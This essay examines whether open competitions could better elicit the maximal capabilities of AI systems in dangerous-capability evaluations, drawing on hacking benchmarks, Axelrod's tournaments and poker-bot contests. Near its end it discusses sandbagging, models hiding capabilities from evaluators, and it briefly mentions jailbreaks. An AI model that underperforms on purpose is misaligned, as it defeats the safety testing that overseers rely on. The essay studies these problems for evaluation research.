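# Open competitions as a way to find the maximal capability of AI systems in dangerous-capability evaluations

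## What capability elicitation is and why outside entrants might find more

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and so do government institutes and independent organisations. *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, one of the independent testers, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies under which finding a specific ability in a model triggers extra safeguards or delays its release.

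*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, try to get the model to do them, and withhold or restrict the model if it succeeds. In computer security, the common proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a puzzle from human hacking contests. The solver must exploit a deliberately flawed program or decode a file to reach a secret string called the flag. Finding the flag proves that the attack worked, so a computer can mark the attempt.

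If the evaluators cannot get the model to complete the proxy tasks, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability, but they may not have tried the right things. Barnett and Thiergart list "adequate capability elicitation" among the assumptions that such a conclusion needs, and they doubt that evaluators can always justify it. When the assumption fails, the evaluators report a lower ability than the model has, which is called under-elicitation.

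### Why evaluators look for the upper limit

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know the most a model can do, rather than its typical performance, because an attacker can run it a hundred times and discard ninety-nine failures. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave three reasons for enhancing models somewhat before testing them. First, someone may steal the model, or its developer may publish it, and whoever then has it can retrain it. Second, once a model is in wide use, many people will try many prompts and tools. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to do when evaluators actively try to bring that ability out.

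Typical and best-case performance also require different tests. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that large samples matter only for measuring the average, and that the upper limit is what a system can do with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles. They also caution that one success shows a feat is feasible but is little evidence of how often the system would repeat it. This caution applies to every contest winner.

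Nobody observes a model's maximal capability directly. A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that another would succeed. In its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behaviour alone gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. A competition can therefore at most raise the lower bound, and whether it would raise it further than an in-house team is an empirical question.

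### What elicitation consists of

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance on a task from an already trained model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has drawn up a checklist for this work and describes the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, or give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They can also generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Often they put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and memory and lets the model act, see the outcome and act again. METR also includes fine-tuning, a short course of further training. The institute cites research estimating that such methods improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing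 power in training.

Because that gain is so large, a statement that a model "cannot" do something means little on its own. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities without an account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

Much of elicitation is mundane troubleshooting. METR sorts failures by how easily evaluators can fix them. A failure is spurious if, for example, the scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A model that reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept has probably reached a real limit. Other failures fall in between, because fixing them on one task would cause problems on others. METR presents these categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment, which suggests that elicitation still relies heavily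 on judgment.

Apollo Research coined the phrase "evals gap" to describe how the quality and quantity of evaluations needed for rigorous safety statements could outpace what exists. Later writers often use it more narrowly, for the difference between what a test shows and what better elicitation would show. Apollo Research treated that difference as part of the problem, and wrote that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried".

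### Two results that later teams overturned

People arguing for better elicitation often cite two episodes from 2024. The models involved are long out of date, but the numbers show how large the error can be and where it comes from.

In April 2024, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of security tests from Meta. Some required a model to exploit memory flaws, which are errors in how a program handles its working memory. The best scores were 5% on buffer overflows, the simpler kind, and 24% on a more varied group called advanced memory corruption. The paper concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported 100% and 76% on the same two groups with a system called Project Naptime.

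The original test gave the model a whole source file and required an answer with no room to reason or try anything out, unlike the way human experts work. Naptime gave the model a debugger, a way to run small scripts and up to sixteen steps, and it checked each proposed solution automatically.

The other episode concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the wider benchmark, notes that people and AI agents can rarely solve such challenges in a single attempt. In the first published results, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. Google DeepMind then reported 29% for Gemini 1.0 on a reduced set, and another group reached 72% with an elaborate scaffold. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported 95% with familiar methods: common tools, a fuller record of earlier steps,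 prompts that made the model reason and plan, and several attempts. That result relied on a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning. With GPT-4o alone the team reached 92%, after five weeks of work according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025).

The headline pairs of scores reflect several changes, not just one. The 76% was GPT-4 Turbo's score, but the 24% was not. The 40% and the 92% also come from different models, and Turtayev and colleagues had dropped 15 tasks that their agents could not attempt fairly, most of them because they relied on internet resources that were no longer available. A better comparison uses the same model throughout and separates the effect of extra tries from the effect of the new set-up.

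| Test and model | Old set-up, one try | Old set-up, many tries | New set-up, many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% (20 tries) | 100% (20 tries) |
| Advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo, with better crash detection | 32% | 42% (20 tries) | 76% (20 tries) |
| The same, after removal of an unintended shortcut | 26% | 32% (20 tries) | 55% (20 tries) |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 30% | 50% (10 tries) | 92% (5 tries) |

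The new set-up accounted for nearly all the improvement on buffer overflows, where a single try with Naptime already gave 71%. The improvement on memory corruption is real but a good deal smaller than "24% to 76%" suggests, because Glazunov and Brand found that some of the test programs contained an unintended easy crash. On InterCode-CTF, the agents sometimes produced flags from unrelated tasks, and Turtayev and colleagues suspected that part of the benchmark had leaked into the models' training data. Leakage can hardly explain the whole gap, though, since the same model, GPT-4o, had scored 30% in the plain set-up. The older GPT-4 scored 47% in that set-up, so an evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly ranked it above GPT-4o in what the two could do with help.

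Some evidence also comes from outside the tests. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts that by November 2024 Naptime's successor had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

Both corrections came from single teams, not contests. Project Zero is part of Google, and Turtayev and colleagues worked at Palisade Research, a small research organisation. The two episodes are direct evidence that a second team, with different habits and a motive to do better, can find a lot that the first one missed. Extending this to an open field of entrants needs a further argument.

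### The case for open entry

In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they do not expect another team to improve much on their score, and recommends checking this, ideally by having another team try. An open competition, in which outside teams enter systems they have built or configured themselves, amounts to running that check many times. Petrov and Volkov, who had both worked on the InterCode-CTF result, proposed "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the highest performance out of AI systems on a given task. They tried the idea in two hacking contests in March 2025.

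Many teams working independently are more likely than one team to find the set-up that brings out a hidden ability. Suppose each team has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. With twenty teams, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In general, if each of *n* teams has a chance *p* of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It does not matter that most entries are poor, because only the best one counts.

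Apollo Research describes a similar pattern with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that the model is hard to break. Users then break it within hours or days because there are far more of them, even though they are no better on average than the developer's staff.

The formula overstates the benefit, however, because it assumes that teams work independently. If all twenty teams run the same scaffold on the same model, they are closer to one attempt than to twenty. Each added team also helps less as the field grows. If teams' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. If the entrants barely differ, that extra standard deviation is a very small improvement in score.

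Entrants must also try hard. The InterCode-CTF result took five weeks of paid work, and a hobbyist's free weekend is not a comparable effort. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one demanding experiment, in which AI agents wrote a compiler, at about $20,000, which is more than many outsiders would spend for a chance at a prize. If the average entrant does much worse than a professional evaluator, the best entrant in a large field may only match the professional.

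Outside entrants can supply effort more easily than they can get access to the strongest models. In-house teams can test a model before release, in a version that rarely refuses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported using such "helpful-only" variants. Outsiders normally get the public product, which may refuse hacking tasks. But the institute found no mention of elicitation methods from five of the eight developers it reviewed, including Meta and xAI. Outside entrants can much more easily improve on the in-house results for models like those.

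Finally, the test must not run out of difficulty before the entrants run out of ability.

### Contests that share a name

People use "competition" for both open competitions and host-run tournaments, which differ in who does the elicitation. In an open competition, the entrants do it, so a high score reflects both the model and their ingenuity. In a host-run tournament, the organiser runs every model under the same set-up. This ranks the models fairly, but no entrant is working to improve any model's performance, and a bad scaffold affects them all, so the results can suffer from under-elicitation just as an in-house test can.

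A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Like an open competition, it draws on many independent searchers, but it pays for separate findings instead of the best performance on a common task. Bug bounty records show what people and their tools have found, but seldom what they tried without success or how much an AI system contributed. An elicitation bounty, despite the name, is a prize in an open competition.

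### Human baselines and saturation

A score on a set of puzzles means little unless we know how people do on them. Hacking contests provide this comparison, called the human baseline, with little extra work because thousands of people already enter them. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, took 40 tasks from four such contests and graded each by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In August 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of them, and no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The choice of people matters a great deal, because the fastest of several thousand teams sets a far higher standard than the median participant. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses levels of professional experience instead, and reports that in 2025 models began to complete security tasks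 that typically require more than ten years of experience.

A test is saturated when the best entrants score so near the maximum that it no longer measures their ability. InterCode-CTF was saturated sixteen months after its release, and Kapoor and colleagues list several well-known benchmarks that needed successors within two years. When several entrants in a contest finish at the top, the organiser learns that the maximal capability is at least that high, but not how much higher it might be. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has asked for evaluations that resist saturation and can rule serious risks in as well as out.

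### Where a contest result can mislead

The opposite error to under-elicitation is overfitting, in which an entrant exploits the peculiarities of one test and gets a score that does not carry over to new tasks. The easy crash in the memory-corruption tests shows that this can happen unintentionally. Contests add to the incentive to overfit, since a prize rewards the score rather than the underlying ability. METR's remedy is to develop the scaffold on one set of tasks, measure it on another, and treat a large drop in performance as a warning.

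Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a reason a competition might find less. If a model sandbags, extra effort by the entrants may achieve nothing. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, trying harder to elicit capabilities from a model that conceals them does not change the limit on what an evaluator can detect, though changing the evaluator can. Entrants might also sandbag if keeping their best methods private is worth more to them than the prize.

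The remaining risk is that a contest publicises harmful techniques. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* notes that publication lets outsiders check an evaluation and suggest improvements, but warns that the material itself may be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues released their agent's code and full records on the grounds that their tests had revealed no significant risk, which was easy to defend with a top score of 17.5%. That justification will not apply to a contest that finds the most a dangerous system can do.

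## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran two contests between computer programs, which he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). People wrote the programs by hand, most were short, and nothing dangerous was at stake. The contests are still useful for judging open competitions because Axelrod published detailed scores and the code of the second contest's entries survives. Other researchers have been able to change the rules, rerun the matches and see whether the same entry wins.

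### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In Axelrod's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. The mathematician Albert Tucker named the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he turned an idea of Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher into a story about prison sentences.

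In a single game, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players meet many times and remember what happened, so each can reward or punish the other. A strategy is a rule that specifies a player's move after every possible history of the match.

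Axelrod proves that no strategy is best against every opponent, provided the match is likely to last. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect every time. Another opponent might cooperate until the other player defects, and defect from then on. If each move counts for a fraction *w* of the one before, to allow for the chance that the match ends, cooperating throughout against this opponent scores 3/(1 − *w*) and defecting from the start scores 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperating is better whenever *w* is above one half. The best replies to the two opponents therefore differ on the first move, before a player can tell which one it faces.

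The best possible play in this game therefore depends on the opponents. In two-player poker, analysts can judge a strategy by its exploitability, which is its average loss against the opponent best suited to beat it. A similar worst-case standard works poorly in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting offers the best guarantee available, at least 1 point a move, but two players who always defect get a third of what they would get by cooperating.

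### Fourteen experts and a simple winner

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the prisoner's dilemma well, and he thought the existing research gave little help, since most experiments used people who were seeing the game for the first time. On the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, he recalls that reading about computer chess tournaments gave him the idea of asking experts to submit strategies as programs. He reasoned that recruiting people who knew the game would ensure that each program faced the state of the art. His aim was similar to that of an evaluator who opens a test to outsiders, although the first tournament was open only to people he invited.

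Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen entries. Each entry played a 200-move match against every other entry, a copy of itself and RANDOM, a program that cooperated or defected with equal probability. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times and ranked the entries by their average points per match. Each program would get 600 points in a match if both always cooperated, and 200 if both always defected.

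The winner, with an average of 504, was the shortest program, tit-for-tat, which the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates on the first move and afterwards copies whatever the opponent did on the move before. Here are five moves against an opponent who defects on the third and fifth (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
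|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's choice | C | C | D | C | D | |
| Tit-for-tat's choice | C | C | C | D | C | |
| Opponent's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

Tit-for-tat falls five points behind on the third move, draws level on the fourth and falls behind again on the fifth. It can never get ahead, because the gap between the scores changes only when one player defects alone, which gains that player five points on the other. Each defection by tit-for-tat copies an earlier one by the opponent, so tit-for-tat can never have defected more often than the opponent. It finishes level, or five points behind if the opponent defected on the last move.

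A program that can never outscore its opponent in a match can still win a tournament ranked by total points. Axelrod found that one property separated the successful entries from the rest. They were "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs got about 600 points each in matches against one another, while the others kept setting off chains of retaliation. One of the others, JOSS, played like tit-for-tat but defected one time in ten when it should have cooperated. In one match against tit-for-tat, two such defections led to unbroken mutual defection from the 25th move. JOSS won that match by 241 points to 236, but both scores were far below 600.

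### The entries that decided the order

The nice programs all scored about equally well with one another, so their ranking depended on the other entries, mostly on two that Axelrod called "kingmakers". These two scored poorly themselves but largely determined which of the leaders came first.

The more important kingmaker was DOWNING, named after its author, Leslie Downing. It estimated how likely the opponent was to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, then chose whatever would score best in the long run. It initially assumed that the opponent would not react to its moves, so it defected on the first two. Tit-for-tat and the runner-up, a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, responded in ways that soon made cooperation the better choice for DOWNING, and each scored about 600 points against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. The second kingmaker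 was an entry by Jim Graaskamp. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against it, and no other nice program scored more than 433.

Tit-for-tat's rank depended heavily on two weak entries among the fifteen, DOWNING and Graaskamp's. A recalculation from Axelrod's table of scores shows that without DOWNING, Rudy Nydegger's entry would have won with an average of about 509, ahead of tit-for-tat on 498. Without Graaskamp's entry as well, tit-for-tat would have come eighth, behind every other nice program.

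The experts also failed to find the best strategy for the field they were in. Axelrod identified three programs that would have won if someone had entered them. One was a version of DOWNING that began with a more optimistic assumption. Another, LOOK AHEAD, borrowed its method from chess programs and had already won a preliminary tournament that most of the contestants had read about. The third was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective contestants as a sample entry, so anyone could have won by submitting it unchanged. Open entry is supposed to guard against under-elicitation, but it did not do so here, even with fourteen specialists competing.

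### Sixty-two entries that knew the first result

Axelrod advertised the second tournament in magazines for users of small computers and invited the entrants from the first to try again. Sixty-two entries came from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. All of them had received a detailed report on the first tournament, including the strategies that would have beaten tit-for-tat. Axelrod also stopped telling entrants how long each match would be, so nobody could plan a defection for the final move.

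Tit-for-tat won again, by 434.7 points to 433.9. Contestants could submit somebody else's program, yet only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat. The professors did no better than the other contestants, and long programs did no better than short ones.

Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, but when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came 24th. Other contestants had drawn a different lesson from the report on the first tournament, that forgiving programs would be easy to exploit. A program called TESTER defected on the first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER went back to cooperating and then played tit-for-tat. If not, it soon began to defect on every other move. Tit-for-two-tats retaliated only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliated against TESTER. TESTER hurt the forgiving programs without gaining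 much from them and finished only 46th, so it was another entry that affected the ranking more than its own place would suggest.

Axelrod tested whether the result depended on who had happened to enter. He found that programs' scores against just five of the entries accounted for 96% of the variation in their overall scores. He then calculated what would have happened if each of these five entries, or the part of the scores they did not account for, had carried five times its actual weight. Tit-for-tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other. He also simulated a long series of tournaments in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out, and tit-for-tat was still in the lead after a thousand rounds.

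That is better evidence than most contests provide about their winners. But a program by Robert Leyland, which had come 49th in the real tournament, won the sixth imaginary one. Every variant also reused scores from the same 63 programs, so the tests could not show how tit-for-tat would do against strategies nobody had submitted.

### Changing the format and the scoring rule

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed the scores of the first tournament to see whether different rules would have produced a different winner. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) If entries are ranked by matches won, as in most sports, tit-for-tat comes last with no wins, and the entry with the most wins, 12, came 11th on points. Across all entries, the correlation between the ranking by wins and the ranking by points is −0.10, which is indistinguishable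 from zero.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the rules told contestants to maximise their points, and a ranking by wins judges them on a different task. Rapoport and colleagues reply that most of the entries look as if they were built to win individual matches anyway. Even so, wins are a strange measure of success in this game. A program that always defects can never lose a match, because no opponent can defect more often, and a contest scored by wins would reward it for reducing everyone's score to 1 point a move.

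The objection based on changing the format is stronger, because it keeps the scoring by points. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42.1% of these contests, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and another nice entry, which Amnon Rapoport himself had written with William Stein, won 24.8%.

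The finalists were mostly nice programs, and there was usually no kingmaker among them to lift tit-for-tat above the rest. Tit-for-tat scored 595 points against each of its two main rivals, and the rival scored 600. Those are exactly the scores that result when the rival cooperates for 198 moves and then defects on the last two. In a final between programs that otherwise cooperate, defecting at the end was enough to decide the title, and it was possible only because everyone knew that the match would last 200 moves.

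The winner can also depend on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues cite a long series of simulations in which different winners emerged when the points for each outcome changed, although the game was still a prisoner's dilemma. They conjecture that tit-for-tat might lose Axelrod's own tournament under other payoffs, but they did not rerun it to check.

In later contests, strategies have also ranked differently by points than by wins. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament with 19 strategies in 2012. Its results appear in *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for Axelrod-Python, a software library for running such contests. The strategy with the highest average score, a generous variant of tit-for-tat, came 16th in matches won. One designed to extort points from its opponents came second in wins and 18th in average score.

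### Running the old code again

The code of the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code of the entries to the second survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got it to run on modern computers with as few changes as possible. Axelrod had run the tournament only once, but because some of the programs make random choices, Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times.

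Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of breaking out of a run of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems to be random or hostile. Tit-for-tat has the highest average score, so it was the right winner for Axelrod's field, but more than a third of the time chance would have made another program the winner.

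Knight and colleagues found a bug in the surviving code of the original runner-up, by Danny Champion. The program counts how often its opponent has cooperated, but does not reset the count when a new match begins. With the bug corrected, it falls from second place to 12th. Nobody knows whether the error affected the published result, since Axelrod may have run each match separately, in which case the count would have started from zero each time. The leading programs score so closely that the large drop in rank reflects only a small difference in points. Tit-for-tat averages 2.88 points a move in the reruns, and Champion's program averages 2.79.

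The team then tested what would have happened with a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and added every possible combination of one, two, three or four of them to the original field, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of these, depending on how many strategies were added, so it is hard to beat as long as the original entries make up most of the field. All the entrants had read that tit-for-tat won the first tournament, and many of them tried to improve on it or cooperate with it, so the 62 entries explored far fewer than 62 distinct ideas.

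Putting all 272 programs into one tournament produces very different results, as does adding noise, a small chance that a program's move is switched to the opposite one.

| Field | Chance of error per move | Tit-for-tat's place | Best of the original entries (its place in 1980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 63 programs | None | 1st | Tit-for-tat, 1st (1st) |
| Original 63 programs | 1% | 28th | Mark Batell's, 1st (47th) |
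| All 272 programs | None | 57th | Borufsen's, 16th (3rd) |
| All 272 programs | 1% | 70th | Mark Batell's, 5th (47th) |
| All 272 programs | 5% | 69th | Robyn Dawes and Mark Batell's, 3rd (36th) |

Noise hurts tit-for-tat because it copies accidents too. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection on the next move, the first then copies it back, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. A second accident can lead to constant mutual defection, at 1 point each, as happened in the match with JOSS. Knight and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to judge the 1980 entries under noise, since many authors would have planned for errors if the rules had included them. Still, the program that does best under 1% noise placed only 47th in the original ranking.

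In the noiseless contest of 272 programs, researchers had produced eleven of the top sixteen with automated training methods, such as repeatedly altering a program and keeping the versions that scored well. These programs cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones, which no entrant in 1980 had managed to do without losing too many points elsewhere. Their success suggests that the two original tournaments, despite drawing both experts and amateurs, were some way from the limit of what a program could achieve. Getting further took sustained searching by people with better tools, and an in-house team can supply that effort as well as an open field can.

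### Entrants who worked together

In 2004, twenty years after Axelrod's book, researchers organised an anniversary contest. Rapoport and colleagues report that it had 223 programs and included noise, and that competitors could submit more than one program, which many did. A team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised one another by a prearranged sequence of opening moves. Most of them then cooperated with the team's chosen program while it defected against them, and defected against outsiders to keep their scores down. The chosen program won the contest. The organisers held another contest in 2005, and coordinated entries were an issue there too.

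The helpers are deliberate kingmakers, whereas DOWNING had been one by accident. A program gets 5 points a move by defecting against a helper that cooperates, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. If helpers make up a fifth of the field, the chosen program's average therefore rises by 0.4 points a move. In the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, first place and 12th were only 0.09 apart, so a team with enough helpers can win with a mediocre player.

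An organiser can limit each team to one entry, but cannot easily stop separate entrants from making private agreements. It is not obvious that the Southampton team did anything wrong, since the rules permitted multiple entries. Exploiting that rule took some ingenuity, and the win was a real achievement, but it was poor evidence about how to play the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger.

These difficulties are worst in games where entrants earn points by playing one another. In a hacking challenge, a team that finds the flag has succeeded no matter who else is competing, but its rank still depends on who entered, how long the contest lasted and whether speed earned extra points. The list of challenges an AI system solved is therefore better evidence of what it can do than its rank is.

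## Poker competitions between programs

Unlike Axelrod's tournaments, two-player poker has a standard of good play that does not depend on who has entered, because one player wins whatever the other loses. Researchers can therefore compare the leading programs in a poker contest with the best possible play as well as with the other entrants. Two researchers did this in 2016 and found that leading programs from the main open competition had very large weaknesses.

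Most of these contests use heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can give up the hand (fold), match the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to their full stack of chips. At the start of each hand, one player must bet a fixed sum, the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. They swap roles every hand, so a player who always folds loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand, or 75 per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

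### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

The University of Alberta hosted the first competition in 2006, using a simpler form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, lists five teams. Three came from universities (Alberta, Carnegie Mellon and Monash), and the other two were individuals from California and Denmark. Entrants submitted finished programs, and the organisers ran the matches.

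In one event that year, BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy by a wide margin, and Teddy beat BluffBot. With results like these, the final order depends on how the organisers add up the scores. By 2012 they were naming two winners in each game, as a member of the Alberta team explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*. The "total bankroll" event ranked programs by their winnings against the whole field. The "instant runoff" event eliminated the biggest losers one at a time, so the last programs left had to beat each other.

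The two rules often produced different rankings. In the 2012 no-limit game, Alberta's program Hyperborean did not lose to any opponent, but a program called Little.Rock won the total bankroll event by taking more chips from the weak entries. The rankings differed more in 2017, when thirteen programs entered. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) reports that PokerBot5 came second on total bankroll, 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands behind the winner. In the runoff it came fifth, losing an average of 21 big blinds per 100 hands to the four programs above it.

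The organisers' other problem was luck, since a bad player with good cards can beat a good player even over thousands of hands. They dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the programs' seats the second time, so that each program played both sides. People could not play these "duplicate" matches fairly because they would remember the cards, but the organisers could reset a program's memory. In 2006 the programs played more than a quarter of a million hands this way, according to the University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*.

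Even so, close results remained doubtful. In 2017 the organisers had only about 65% confidence in the order of the top two programs on total bankroll, and could not run enough extra matches to settle it. In 2016 they announced a wrong result. They had run additional matches to separate the top four programs, but a software error dealt the same sequence of cards in every one of these matches. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, compared this to having a sample of two. After a member of the public spotted the error, Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8, which Spice (2016) had reported in third place in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, moved up to first.

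The competition also provides some of the best evidence for open entry. In 2012 a hobbyist, Eric Jackson, won both two-player events in the fixed-bet game with his program Slumbot. The Alberta team had supercomputers, while Jackson had low-end machines with too little memory for the program's data, so he stored it on disk. This was slow and took four months of computing, but it let Slumbot tell apart many more hands than its rivals could.

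### How a leading program can lose more than a player who always folds

A strategy's exploitability is its average loss against the opponent that does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who chooses at random, but loses every game to someone who always chooses paper. Choosing at random has an exploitability of zero. Two-player poker also has strategies, called Nash equilibrium strategies, that do not lose on average to any opponent if the players take each seat equally often. The full no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a computer to work through, so the competition programs only approximated an equilibrium.

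Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how good the approximations were. Their method, local best response, plays against a program with full access to its strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. After every action by the program, the method updates the probabilities of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program could hold. It then chooses the action that would win the most if nobody bet again. Suppose that there are *P* chips in the pot and no bet to match, that the program would fold to a bet of *a* chips with probability *f*, and that the method would otherwise win the hand with probability *q*. The bet is then worth

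*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*q*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *q*)*a*].

This method looks only one move ahead, so a perfect adversary would win at least as much. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older versions of Hyperborean and the programs that came second and third in 2016, Slumbot and Act1. All four lost more than 3 big blinds a hand, at least four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot lost about 4.0 and Act1 about 3.3. In the competition, Slumbot had lost to the winner by only 0.012 big blinds a hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it head to head.

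The main cause was card abstraction. To make the game small enough to solve, the programmers had grouped similar hands and made their programs play every hand in a group identically. An opponent who can tell those hands apart can bet heavily when ahead and save money when behind. Unfamiliar bet sizes could not explain most of the losses, which appeared even when the method could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips. The programs' simplified games almost always included those bets. But a program that grouped no cards had a different weakness. To save memory, it considered very few bet sizes, and it lost about 2.4 big blinds a hand to an opponent who used other sizes.

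No entrant had exposed these weaknesses, for two reasons. First, the top three programs of 2016 shared a basic design, and each was designed to approximate an equilibrium rather than exploit the others' mistakes. Second, the only information available to an entrant during a match is how its opponent plays the cards it is dealt, whereas Lisý and Bowling could query the whole strategy. An entrant without that access would probably have won much less than 3 big blinds a hand.

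The contest may even have rewarded exploitable play. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, note that removing a program's rarest actions improves its results against opponents that do not adapt, but also makes it more predictable and so easier to exploit. Their program Baby Tartanian8, which won in 2016, used a related simplification to fit the competition's limit on disk space. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make it highly exploitable, but they did not test it.

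The search for weaknesses nearly suffered from under-elicitation itself. When the method could use 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won only 0.6 big blinds a hand from the 2013 version of Hyperborean, less than a player would lose by always folding. When it had to wait until the third round to bet, it won 5.1. It had been betting too early, before the shared cards gave it useful information. A tester who had tried only the first setting would have greatly underestimated Hyperborean's weaknesses.

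### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better they did than the worst of the four, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses in the program.

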